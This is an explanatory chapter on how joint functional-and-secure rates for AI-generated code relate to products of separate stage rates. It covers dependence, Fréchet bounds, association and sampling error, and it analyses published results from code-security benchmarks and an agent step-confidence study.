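A paper's definition of a rate does not always show how the authors calculated it. Huang and colleagues define their conditional rate as an average over tasks, with zeros for the failures. Yet in all 35 combinations of model and method in their main comparison, the functional rate times the conditional rate equals the joint rate, apart from rounding. For the unmodified Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, for example, 91.00 percent of 76.47 percent is 69.59 percent, which is the joint rate in the paper. A true average over tasks would be unlikely to match every time, so they presumably pooled the counts. Wang and colleagues' published figures fit the same pattern. A reader with all three rates can check for pooling by doing the multiplication, although the joint rate is then already known.

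### Security rates that cannot be multiplied

Some published security rates are unconditional. The Secure Rate that Gadey and colleagues report is the share of all generated programs that pass the security check, whether or not they are functional. Multiplying it by the functional rate gives the joint rate only if function and security are independent.

The SVEN security rate (SVEN-SR), named after an earlier method for making models write safer code, is the share of distinct compiling programs that are secure. It is conditional on compiling but not on passing functional tests, so the denominator includes programs that fail those tests. With the security comment in front, StarCoder2 often wrote only more comments, which contain no vulnerability but do nothing. Its SVEN-SR was 81.7 percent, while its joint rate was 13.7 percent.

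Removing duplicates also distorts the rate. Suppose a model writes the same insecure program eight times and two different secure ones. Only 20 percent of the ten programs are secure. Removing the duplicates leaves three programs, two of them secure, so SVEN-SR is 67 percent. Repeats are likely when the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, is low. Huang and colleagues set it to 0.1 and generated 100 programs per task. Wang and colleagues instead calculate SVEN-SR for each task and then average the results, which also brings back the averaging problem.

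The following table applies to one attempt per task, with the same number of programs generated for every task.

| Measure | Denominator | Times pass@1, does it give the joint rate? |
|---|---|---|
| secure-pass@1 or func-sec@1 | All programs | No need, as it already is the joint rate |
| secure@1-pass from pooled counts | All functional programs | Yes, exactly |
| secure@1-pass or Secure@Pass1 averaged over tasks | Functional programs within each task | Only if the covariance is zero |
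| secure@1 or Secure Rate | All programs | Only if function and security are independent |
| SVEN-SR | Distinct programs that compile | No, in general |

If SVEN-SR were computed from pooled counts, with the duplicates left in, multiplying it by the compilation rate would give the share of all programs that compile and show no known weakness. The product would still not measure how many of them work.

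### Partial credit for tests

The share of tests that a model's programs pass differs from the share of programs that pass all their tests, though the two are easily confused. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists them as separate measures, since pass@k credits a program only if it passes every test.

Suppose ten programs have ten tests each, and 90 of the 100 tests pass. The ten failures might all belong to one program, which leaves 90 percent of the programs functional, or each program might fail one test, which leaves none functional. A test pass rate of 90 percent is consistent with both outcomes and everything in between, so it can't serve as a factor in a joint rate for programs.

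*DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports both the share of tests passed and the share of programs that passed every test, for functional and security tests. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, passed 73.2 percent of the functional tests for Python, but only 38.6 percent of its programs passed every functional test. It passed 72.7 percent of the security tests, and 34.5 percent of its programs passed every security test. Multiplying the two test pass rates gives an estimate that 53 percent of its programs passed every test of both kinds, but only 14.8 percent did.

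Partial credit can be useful for judging how close a model is to a correct solution, but it makes less sense for security, because an attacker needs only one weakness that works. A program that blocks nine attacks out of ten would get 90 percent of the credit and still be unsafe. Patir and colleagues examined ten programs that failed to control their inputs properly. Nine of them contained a check that looked reasonable but did not stop the attack.

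### The sampling error of a chained estimate

A chained estimate is no more precise than a direct count, even though it uses the results of all three stages. In the example of 1,000 programs, the product of the three conditional rates is 500/1,000, the same as the direct count. Since both methods give the same number from the same programs, they have the same sampling error.

The arithmetic confirms this. The relative variance of an estimate is its variance divided by the square of its value. For a rate r measured on n independent programs, it is (1 − r)/(n × r). Counting the joint outcome directly gives 0.50/(1,000 × 0.50) = 0.001. For a product, the relative variances of the factors add up, to a good approximation when the errors are small:

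| Stage | Programs that enter | Conditional rate | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.00025 |
| Test suite | 800 | 0.75 | 0.00042 |
| Sanitizer | 600 | 0.833 | 0.00033 |
| Product | | 0.50 | 0.00100 |

The totals agree because each stage contributes 1 divided by the number of programs that pass, minus 1 divided by the number that enter. The intermediate counts cancel, leaving 1/500 − 1/1,000 = 0.001. The square root of 0.001 is the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) as a fraction of the estimate, about 3.2 percent. The estimate is 50 percent, so the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, and a 95 percent confidence interval for the joint rate runs from about 47 to 53 percent.

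Chaining can improve precision if the last check takes more compute than the earlier ones and the tester runs it on only some of the survivors. Suppose the tester can do only 150 sanitizer runs. The tester could generate 250 programs, of which about 150 would reach the sanitizer and 125 would pass, giving an estimate of 0.50 with a relative variance of 1/125 − 1/250 = 0.004. The tester could instead compile and test 1,000 programs and run the sanitizer on 150 of the 600 survivors, chosen at random. If 125 of these pass, the chained estimate is still 0.50, but its relative variance is 0.002. The improvement comes from compiling and testing 750 more programs.

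All of these calculations assume that the programs are independent, which is doubtful when many of them attempt the same task. If the 1,000 programs are ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, and the attempts at a task always succeed or fail together, the tester has only 100 independent results. The relative variance is then 0.01 instead of 0.001, and the standard error rises from 1.6 to 5 percentage points for both the direct count and the chained estimate.

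Generating more programs for the same tasks does not remove this error. Huang and colleagues' main comparison has 100 programs per task but only 18 tasks. Wendlinger and colleagues ran each test ten times and give 95 percent intervals that mostly extend about one point either way. These intervals measure variation between runs on the same tasks, and a different selection of tasks could change the results by considerably more.

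## How dependence between stages changes the product

Some benchmarks publish only unconditional rates, such as the share of all programs that pass the tests and the share of all programs that are secure. The chain rule needs conditional rates, so the joint rate cannot be calculated from these figures alone. Multiplying them assumes that the stages are independent. The result may be too low or too high, depending on whether programs that fail one stage also tend to fail the others.

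### Covariance and the limits on the joint rate

Let X be 1 for a program that passes the first stage and 0 for one that fails it, and let Y do the same for the second stage. The average of X over all programs is the first pass rate, p1, and the average of Y is the second, p2. The product XY is 1 only for a program that passes both stages, so its average is the joint rate. The covariance of X and Y is the average of (X − p1) × (Y − p2), and multiplying out the brackets gives

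covariance = joint rate − p1 × p2

or, rearranged,

joint rate = p1 × p2 + covariance

The formula for averages over tasks had the same form, but here the covariance is between the results of individual programs. In the earlier example of 1,000 programs, 600 passed the tests, 640 ran without a sanitizer alert and 500 did both. The product of the two rates is 0.60 × 0.64 = 0.384 and the joint rate is 0.50, so the covariance is 0.50 − 0.384 = 0.116. A positive covariance, or positive dependence, means that programs pass both stages more often than they would if the results were independent.

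Even without the covariance, the two rates put limits on the joint rate. Take 100 programs, of which 60 pass the first stage and 70 pass the second. No more than 60 can pass both. The joint rate is lowest when the 40 programs that fail the first stage and the 30 that fail the second are all different, which leaves 30 that pass both. In general,

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ joint rate ≤ min(p1, p2)

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. Here the product is 0.42, but the joint rate could be anything from 0.30 to 0.60.

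The joint pass rate reaches its upper limit, the lower of the two stage rates, when a program cannot pass one stage without passing the other. A program has to compile before it can pass any tests, so with a compilation rate of 0.80 and an unconditional test rate of 0.60, the joint rate is 0.60, while the product of the two rates is 0.48.

Researchers often report the correlation ρ instead of the covariance. It is the covariance divided by √(p1(1 − p1)) × √(p2(1 − p2)), which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. Unequal pass rates narrow that range. With rates of 0.60 and 0.70, the correlation can only lie between −0.53 and 0.80, so a moderate correlation may be close to the largest possible.

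For n stages, the upper limit is the lowest of the n rates, and the lower limit is the sum of the rates minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. The table shows the limits for three stages with equal rates.

| Rate at each stage | Lowest possible joint rate | Product | Highest possible joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.343 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.729 | 0.90 |
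| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.857 | 0.95 |

For a strong model, the product can be too low by much more than it can be too high. With a pass rate of 0.90 at each of the three stages, it can overstate the share of programs that pass all three by at most 2.9 percentage points, but it can understate that share by up to 17.1. Rare, independent failures seldom fall on the same program, so removing all overlap would make only a few more programs fail, while complete overlap would make many more pass.

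### When the product is a lower bound

The product can never overestimate the share of programs that pass every stage if the stage results meet a condition called association. Esary, Proschan and Walkup described this condition in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (1966), a report for Boeing, because they wanted a safe estimate of the reliability of systems with repairable parts. They published the general theory in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967).

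Random variables X1, X2 and so on up to Xn are associated if

covariance of f(X1, ..., Xn) and g(X1, ..., Xn) ≥ 0

for every pair of nondecreasing functions f and g. When each variable is a pass or a fail, it is enough to check functions that are themselves either 0 or 1. Such a function is a rule for accepting programs, for instance "passes stages 1 and 2" or "passes at least two of the three stages". It is nondecreasing if changing one of a program's fails to a pass never turns acceptance into rejection. The stages are then associated if, for any two such rules, the programs that satisfy one are at least as likely as programs in general to satisfy the other.

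The lower bound follows quickly. Let f be the rule "passes stage 1" and g the rule "passes all the other stages". Association gives

P(passes all stages) ≥ p1 × P(passes stages 2 to n)

Splitting off stage 2 in the same way, then stage 3 and so on, gives

P(passes all stages) ≥ p1 × p2 × ... × pn

Two stages are associated whenever their covariance is zero or more. There are six nondecreasing rules for two stages: accept nothing, accept everything, require stage 1, require stage 2, require both, or require at least one. In every pair except "require stage 1" and "require stage 2", one rule accepts everything the other accepts, so their covariance cannot be negative. The covariance of the remaining pair is zero or more by assumption.

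With three or more stages, positive correlation between every pair is not enough. These ten programs show why:

| Number of programs | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | pass | pass | fail |
| 2 | pass | fail | pass |
| 2 | fail | pass | pass |
| 4 | fail | fail | fail |

In an example with ten programs and three stages, each stage passes four programs. Any two stages have two passing programs in common, compared with an expected 1.6 if they were independent, so every pair of stages is positively correlated. Yet no program passes all three stages, so the product of the pass rates, 0.064, is higher than the actual rate of zero. This happens because passing stage 1 is negatively correlated with passing both stages 2 and 3. 40 percent of the programs pass stage 1 and 20 percent pass both of the others, but these groups don't overlap. A tester who has checked only pairs of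 stages therefore cannot be sure that the product is a lower bound on the share of programs that pass all three.

Esary and colleagues also give ways to establish association without checking every pair of rules. Independent variables are associated, and so are nondecreasing functions of associated variables. Variables are also associated if their possible combinations can be ordered so that each is at least as good in every respect as the one before it. Their example is a device that stays broken once it breaks, so its record over time is always a run of working periods followed by a run of failed ones.

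The unconditional rates of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 in the earlier example have this form because a program that failed one check counted as failing all the later ones. Each program's record could therefore only be pass-pass-pass, pass-pass-fail, pass-fail-fail or fail-fail-fail. The product of such rates can never exceed the joint rate, and in the example it was 0.24, below the joint rate of 0.50.

Esary and colleagues describe their bound as conservative, which they say is usually what people want in practice. A conservative bound suits an engineer who must not overestimate the safety of a machine, but it is less helpful for ranking models, since two models with the same product may differ in how often they pass every stage.

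By the same theorem, if the parts are associated, the probability that they all fail is also at least the product of their separate failure probabilities. Positive dependence therefore helps a series system and harms a system with backups. One failure stops a series system, so failures do the least damage when they occur together. Backups are useful only if they keep working when the main part fails.

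### Common causes

Parts often fail together because one event, such as a power cut, disables several of them. Safety engineers describe such events with the beta-factor model, which attributes a fraction β of each part's failures to causes shared with the other parts and the rest to causes specific to that part.

Consider three parts in series. A shared event with a probability of 0.05 disables all of them, and each part also has a private cause of failure with a probability of 0.05. All four causes are independent. Each part works if neither its private cause nor the shared one occurs, so its reliability is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The product for three parts is

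0.9025 × 0.9025 × 0.9025 = 0.735

But the system works whenever none of the four causes occurs, which has a probability of

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.815

The product is too low because it counts the shared event three times, whereas multiplying conditional rates counts it only once. If the first part works, the shared event has not happened, so the second and third parts can fail only from their own private causes. The chain rule then gives 0.9025 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.815.

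The size of the error depends on how much of the failure probability is shared, which is about half in this example. If each part kept its reliability of 0.9025 but all failures came from the shared event, the three parts would always fail together and the system's reliability would also be 0.9025. Without any shared cause, it would be 0.735. The system's reliability cannot drop below the product in this model, because each part's result is a nondecreasing function of independent variables that indicate whether each cause is absent.

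The error is larger and more dangerous when the parts back each other up. If the system needed only one of the three parts to work, it would fail with a probability of about 0.050, almost all of it from the shared event. Multiplying the three failure probabilities of 0.0975 gives about 0.0009, which is too low by a factor of 54.

In generated code too, a single mistake can cause failures at more than one stage. For example, a model might put the call that frees a block of memory in the wrong function, so that the block is freed too early. The program then prints garbage, which fails the test, and also triggers a use-after-free alert. The testing procedure can also make the test and sanitizer results dependent, as when AddressSanitizer stops a test at a memory error.

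### Tasks of varying difficulty

Stages can also depend on each other without any shared event, because some tasks are harder than others. Software engineers studied this effect in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority result. The technique is most valuable if the programs fail independently, because a majority of them will then rarely be wrong on the same input.

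In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The researchers ran every version on the same million randomly generated test cases and compared the results with those of a trusted program. All 27 versions were right more than 99 percent of the time, and six never failed. If failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 tests, given their individual failure rates. They failed together on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight versions failed.

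The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and the shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved versions from both universities. One of these faults was in a check for whether three points lie on a straight line. Some programs tested only for an angle of 0 degrees between the points, although 180 degrees also makes a straight line. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. Knight and Leveson stress that their result comes from one application and may not extend to others.

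In their published counts, at least one of the 27 versions failed on 16,461 of the million tests, whereas independent failures would have affected about 18,800. Because of the same dependence, a series system, which needs every version to be right, would have worked more often than the product of the success rates implies.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why even programs written with no contact between the teams should fail together. Their model starts from all the programs that people might write to a given specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of these programs that fail on it. If two programs are independent random picks, both fail on a particular input x with probability θ(x)². For an input that is also random, the probability is the average of this square over all inputs, weighted by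 how often each occurs:

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, the result would be only the square of the average θ. The variance of θ is positive unless θ is the same for all inputs that occur in use. So failures are independent only if all these inputs are equally difficult, which is hardly realistic.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example of how large the error from assuming independence can be. The system in the example has five possible inputs. One of them arrives 99 percent of the time, and every program handles it correctly. On each of the other four, between 10 and 70 percent of programs fail. A random program fails on a random input with probability 0.0058, and squaring this gives 0.0000336. The true probability that two programs both fail is 0.0037, about 110 times as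 high. If one program fails, the input must be one of those four, so the probability that the other also fails rises from 0.6 percent to 64 percent.

The argument carries over to a code benchmark, where one program goes through several stages, because a hard task can lower its chances at each of them. Suppose that half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. A program for an easy task passes each of three stages with a probability of 0.95, and a program for a hard task passes each with a probability of 0.45. For any one task, the three results are independent. With 16,000 programs the expected numbers are:

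| | Programs at the start | Pass stage 1 | Also pass stage 2 | Also pass stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 8,000 | 7,600 | 7,220 | 6,859 |
| Hard tasks | 8,000 | 3,600 | 1,620 | 729 |
| All tasks | 16,000 | 11,200 | 8,840 | 7,588 |
| Conditional rate | | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Share of survivors from easy tasks | 50% | 68% | 82% | 90% |

The unconditional rate is 0.70 at every stage, so the product is 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.343, but the joint rate is 7,588/16,000 = 0.474. If every task instead had a pass rate of 0.70 at every stage, the unconditional rates would be the same and the joint rate would be 0.343. The three unconditional rates alone are therefore not enough to tell the two cases apart.

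The conditional rates rise from 0.70 to 0.79 to 0.86 because programs for the hard tasks drop out. Nine-tenths of those programs fail at some stage, most of them before the third. If the third stage is the sanitizer check, the 0.86 doesn't show that the model is better at memory safety than at writing code that compiles, because the sanitizer would pass only 70 percent of the programs if it could run on all of them.

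Varying difficulty guarantees positive dependence here because the same tasks are easier at every stage. The stages are then associated, and the product is a lower bound. In practice, common causes may add to the effect by making results depend on each other even within one task. The two effects add up:

total covariance = covariance of the tasks' pass rates + average covariance within tasks

This formula applies to any two stages when every task has the same number of programs. For the first two stages of the example, the total is 0.5525 − 0.49 = 0.0625, all of which comes from the difference between easy and hard tasks. A tester can separate the two terms only by generating several programs for each task.

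### Negative dependence

Passing one stage can also go with failing another. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the difficulty model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the probability that both programs fail becomes

average of (θA × θB) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

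If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the covariance is negative and backups would do even better than independence predicts. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming this in a real project. They report a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in a separate experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they consider rather contrived.

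Negative dependence between stages lowers the joint pass rate below the product, because it spreads the failures over more programs. It could arise in code if the tasks that are easy to get working are hard to make safe. Joining two strings in C is simple but can easily cause a buffer overflow, while a difficult arithmetic puzzle may need almost no memory handling. If the pass rates are 0.95 for the tests and 0.45 for the sanitizer on half of the tasks, and the reverse on the other half, each stage has an average pass rate of 0.70. The product of these averages is 0.49, but the joint rate is 0.95 × 0.45 ≈ 0.43 if the two results are independent within each task.

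A simpler source is the stub, a function that compiles but does nothing. It is perfectly safe and perfectly useless. Suppose that 100 generated programs compile and 30 of them are stubs, which all fail the tests and all run without an alert. The other 70 are real attempts:

| | Works, no alert | Works, alert | Fails, no alert | Fails, alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubs | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
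| Real attempts | 36 | 24 | 4 | 6 | 70 |
| All | 36 | 24 | 34 | 6 | 100 |

Overall, 60 percent of the programs work and 70 percent are free of alerts. The product is 0.42, but only 36 percent of the programs meet both conditions, so the covariance is negative. Among the real attempts, the covariance is positive, because 60 percent of those that work are free of alerts, compared with 40 percent of those that fail. The stubs alone reverse the sign, so a correlation between function and safety may depend more on how often a model submits a stub than on how it writes code in a real attempt.

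There is a mirror image of the theorem on association as well. Variables are negatively associated if nondecreasing functions of separate groups of them never have a positive covariance, and the product is then an upper bound on the joint rate. Joag-Dev and Proschan, in *Negative Association of Random Variables*, list sampling without replacement among the situations that produce it. Imagine a mechanic who fits three parts taken at random from a box of ten, one of which is faulty. Each part is good with a probability of 0.90, so the product is 0.729. But the probability that all three are good is

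9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 = 0.70

The Fréchet lower limit for three rates of 0.90 is 0.70. The box reaches this limit because it has only one faulty part, so no two of the three can be faulty together.

### The error formula and its use on AI agents

The difference between the joint rate and the product also has an exact formula for any number of stages. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, derive it for AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching for information or using a tool. A common way to estimate whether an agent will succeed is to multiply its confidence in each step. The calculation treats the agent as a series system, in which one wrong step ruins the whole task. (Agents that can retry a failed step do not fit this assumption.)

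Their first proposition is that this product can be wrong even if the confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated, meaning that steps given a confidence of 0.5 succeed half of the time, and likewise for other values. To prove it, they use an agent that takes two steps, both of which succeed if a coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half of the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated and the product is 0.25, but the agent completes the task half of the time. If the second step succeeds on tails instead, the confidence in each step is still calibrated and the product is still 0.25, but the agent never completes the task.

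This result depends on judging each step by its local goal. Lin and colleagues point out that one could instead count a step as successful only if the task can still succeed afterwards. In the second version of the coin example, the first step would then always count as a failure, because it meets its local goal only when the next step is bound to fail. This definition removes the original problem but introduces another, because nobody can observe during a run whether the task can still succeed.

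The second proposition gives the exact error. Write pk for the unconditional success rate of step k, qk for its success rate given that all earlier steps succeeded, and R for the joint rate. For three steps the formula is

R − p1 × p2 × p3 = q1 × (q2 − p2) × p3 + q1 × q2 × (q3 − p3)

A longer chain has one such term for every stage after the first. Each term is the gap between the stage's conditional and unconditional rates, multiplied by the conditional rates of the stages before it and the unconditional rates of the stages after it. In the example with easy and hard tasks, every unconditional rate is 0.70 and the conditional rates are 0.70, 0.789 and 0.858. The second stage contributes 0.70 × 0.089 × 0.70 = 0.044 and the third contributes 0.70 × 0.789 × 0.158 = 0.087. They sum to 0.131, the difference between 0.474 and 0.343.

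Lin and colleagues also express each gap through a correlation:

qk − pk = ρk × √(pk(1 − pk)) × √((1 − Rk−1)/Rk−1)

Here Rk−1 is the probability that all the stages before stage k succeeded, and ρk is the correlation between success at stage k and success at all earlier stages. They call ρk the prefix-coupling coefficient. In the example with easy and hard tasks, it is about 0.30 at the second stage and 0.38 at the third. The last factor in the formula grows as fewer runs survive, from 0.33 when 90 percent of runs have passed every earlier stage to 1 when half have and 3 when 10 percent have. A weak correlation can therefore produce a large gap late in a long chain.

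The sum of the sizes of all the gaps is an upper limit on the error, but this limit is useful mainly for short chains. With 20 steps and a conditional success rate of 0.90 at each, a constant correlation of about 0.13 is enough to raise the limit above 1. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the limit then gives no information about the error.

To measure the coupling in practice, Lin and colleagues ran agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent has to complete chores within 50 steps. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes of 134 games. A planning program supplied with the simulation calculates how many steps remain to the goal, and a step counted as correct if it did not increase this distance. The product of the step rates was well below the true probability that every step up to a given point was correct:

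| Steps | Product of step rates | True joint rate | Difference | Upper limit on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.490 | 0.622 | 0.132 | 0.233 |
| 50 | 0.139 | 0.274 | 0.135 | 0.757 |

By step 50 the true rate is almost twice the product, although the prefix-coupling coefficient that produces this gap is only 0.079 when all games are pooled. Qwen played most games several times, so the researchers could also calculate the coefficient within games, which holds task difficulty constant. It drops to 0.035, which suggests that more than half of the pooled coefficient comes from some games being harder than others. The rest may come from early mistakes that lead to later ones.

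The strength of the coupling depends heavily on what counts as a correct step. The table gives the within-game coefficients for Qwen and for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which played 416 episodes.

| A step is correct if it | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| does not move away from the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| is an action that the simulation allows | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| moves closer to the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

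The 95 percent interval for Llama's 0.021 includes zero, and the one for Qwen's 0.035 barely excludes it. The other four intervals are clearly above zero. Lin and colleagues attribute the weak results to the lenient definition. About 96 percent of Llama's steps satisfied it, which left few failures to correlate. The same problem could affect a code benchmark with an easy stage, such as a compilation check that nearly every program passes.

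A second experiment found much less dependence. The researchers gave a model chains of four unrelated questions, on either school mathematics or general knowledge, in one conversation or in separate ones. Of the four combinations, only mathematics questions in a shared conversation showed a correlation between errors that was distinguishable from zero (0.089, interval 0.023 to 0.159). One positive result in four tests is weak evidence, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. The low dependence is unsurprising, because no question relied on the answer to another. Checks on generated code have far more in common, since they all examine the same program.

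In that one combination, dependence also caused less error than overconfidence. Dependence raised the true joint rate about 0.05 above the product of the actual success rates. The model was overconfident at each step, so the product of its stated confidences was about 0.47 above the product of the actual rates. The two effects partly cancelled, leaving the product of the stated confidences about 0.42 above the true joint rate. Correcting only for dependence would have raised that estimate and made it worse.

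## Measured dependence between working code and secure code

The sign of the dependence between function and security comes down to a comparison of functional programs with broken ones, meaning programs that fail their functional tests. Write f for the share of a model's programs that are functional, a for the share of functional programs that are secure, and b for the share of broken programs that are secure. The joint rate is f × a and the secure rate is f × a + (1 − f) × b, so

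joint rate − product = f × (1 − f) × (a − b)

Dependence is positive when functional programs are secure more often than broken ones, and negative when they are secure less often. The difference between the share of programs that are both functional and secure and the product of the two separate rates cannot exceed 25 percentage points, because f × (1 − f), where f is the share of functional programs, is at most 0.25. This difference also shrinks when nearly all programs work, however strong the dependence is.

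Finding the sign therefore requires a security result for broken programs, which many benchmarks do not publish. *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) asks models to write the complete server side of a web application, then runs functional tests and attacks written by security experts. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks. OpenAI's o1 wrote functional code for 62 percent of the tasks, and code that was functional and also withstood the attacks for 31 percent. OpenAI's smaller model o3-mini had the highest joint rate, 37 percent, with 61 percent functional. These figures give f and a but not b, so they do not determine the sign.

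*CWEval*, published a month earlier, records separate functional and security verdicts for each program, so later studies that use its tasks can report all three rates.

### Strong positive dependence on CWEval

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* reports the functional, secure and joint rates of five models on all 119 CWEval tasks, with five programs per task. The table shows the results for prompts that contain only the task, with no security advice. The product, the difference and the Fréchet range are calculated from the published rates. Differences are in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

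| Model | Functional | Secure | Joint | Product | Joint − product | Fréchet range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 70.9 | 52.3 | 49.9 | 37.1 | +12.8 | 23.2 to 52.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74.1 | 54.8 | 53.6 | 40.6 | +13.0 | 28.9 to 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 70.4 | 51.6 | 48.6 | 36.3 | +12.3 | 22.0 to 51.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 76.5 | 58.0 | 54.6 | 44.4 | +10.2 | 34.5 to 58.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 68.8 | +12.4 | 65.9 to 81.2 |

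Working code and secure code are positively dependent for every model, and the joint rates are close to the highest values the separate rates allow. About 70 percent of Gemma's working programs are secure, compared with 8 percent of its broken ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reaches the upper limit because all its secure programs also work.

A likely reason for the dependence is that CWEval tests security by running the program on an attack input and checking the outcome. A program that crashes or does not compile will usually fail this check too. Some of the dependence would then come from how the benchmark measures security, rather than from any link between the skills of writing working code and writing secure code.

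The self-evaluation study also tried four ways of making the code safer. The first retrieves descriptions of relevant weaknesses and adds them to the prompt. CodeGuarder retrieves examples of vulnerable and repaired code, and AutoGen has a second copy of the model review the program. The study's own method, SecGent, combines retrieved descriptions with tests that the model writes for itself. Joint rate minus product, in percentage points, is positive in all 25 cases:

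| Method | Gemma 4 | GPT-OSS | Qwen2.5-Coder | Qwen3-Coder | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | +12.8 | +13.0 | +12.3 | +10.2 | +12.4 |
| Retrieved descriptions | +13.7 | +12.5 | +13.1 | +11.9 | +6.8 |
| CodeGuarder | +16.5 | +17.2 | +14.7 | +15.2 | +16.2 |
| AutoGen | +10.7 | +8.0 | +10.1 | +9.9 | +8.2 |
| SecGent | +10.9 | +7.7 | +11.8 | +10.1 | +5.7 |

The smallest figure is 5.7, for Sonnet with SecGent, but dependence is still strong there, since about 99 percent of the functional programs are secure, against 14 percent of the broken ones. The figure is small because 92.8 percent of the programs work, which makes f × (1 − f) only 0.067.

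Averaging over tasks does not affect these calculations. Every task has five programs, so the average of the task rates equals the rate over all 595 programs, and the difference is the exact covariance. But the averages do not show whether the covariance arises because some tasks are harder than others or because results are correlated among programs written for the same task.

For Sonnet, the published figures partly show how much of the dependence arises within tasks and how much comes from differences between them. With only the task in the prompt, 483 of its 595 programs are both functional and secure. At least one of five attempts succeeds on 104 tasks (87.4 percent), so the 483 programs make up 93 percent of the attempts at those tasks. The other 15 tasks have no successes. Because results vary so little within tasks, dependence within them can account for at most 5.8 of the 12.4 points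 of covariance. More than half must therefore come from differences between tasks.

Functionality and security can also trade off on particular tasks even when they are positively dependent overall. One CWEval task asks for a JavaScript function that stores a user's text in the header of a web response. Given only the task, Qwen3-Coder wrote five programs that worked but were insecure, because none checked for line breaks, which an attacker can use to add their own header lines. With retrieved descriptions in the prompt, four of the five programs passed the security test but failed the functional one. The program shown in the study accepted only a single language code, although browsers often send a list.

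### Near independence on DUALGAUGE

Patir and colleagues got very different results on their benchmark, which has 307 tasks in each of three languages. Each model wrote one program per task, and a program counts as functional or secure only if it passes every test of that kind. The first five columns of figures below are for Python, where the lowest possible joint rate is zero for every model.

| Model | Functional | Secure | Joint | Highest possible joint | Joint − product, Python | C++ | JavaScript |
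|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium) | 38.6 | 34.5 | 14.8 | 34.5 | +1.5 | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.3 | 23.4 | 8.7 | 23.4 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.9 | 24.0 | 10.2 | 24.0 | +2.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.3 | 20.2 | 8.4 | 20.2 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.8 | 18.8 | 6.5 | 17.8 | +3.2 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.5 | 14.4 | 5.1 | 14.4 | +1.9 | +0.6 | +1.1 |
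| Qwen3 14B | 27.4 | 17.5 | 5.6 | 17.5 | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 29.5 | 20.3 | 7.2 | 20.3 | +1.2 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Codestral 22B | 27.5 | 14.8 | 4.5 | 14.8 | +0.4 | +0.9 | −1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.3 | 19.6 | 6.9 | 19.6 | +1.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

In nearly all cases, functional programs are secure more often than broken ones, but the differences are small. About 38 percent of GPT-5's functional Python programs are secure, compared with 32 percent of its broken ones. Multiplying its functional rate by its secure rate gives 13.3 percent, close to the 14.8 percent of programs that are actually both.

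The same holds for the three coding agents that Patir and colleagues tested, which can run and revise their code before submitting it. OpenAI's Codex has the highest joint rate of any system on Python, 24.3 percent, only 0.6 points above the product. The joint rate is 0.3 to 2.2 points above the product in eight of the nine agent results, and 0.8 points below it for Claude Code on JavaScript.

Neither negative result is good evidence of negative dependence. Codestral wrote no JavaScript program that was both functional and secure, where independence predicts about four in 307. For Claude Code, independence predicts about nine, and the true number was about six. With 39 comparisons, chance alone could easily produce two results like these. Most of the positive differences are also too small to stand out from chance individually, though 37 out of 39 do point the same way. (They all come from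 the same tasks, so they are not 37 separate pieces of evidence.)

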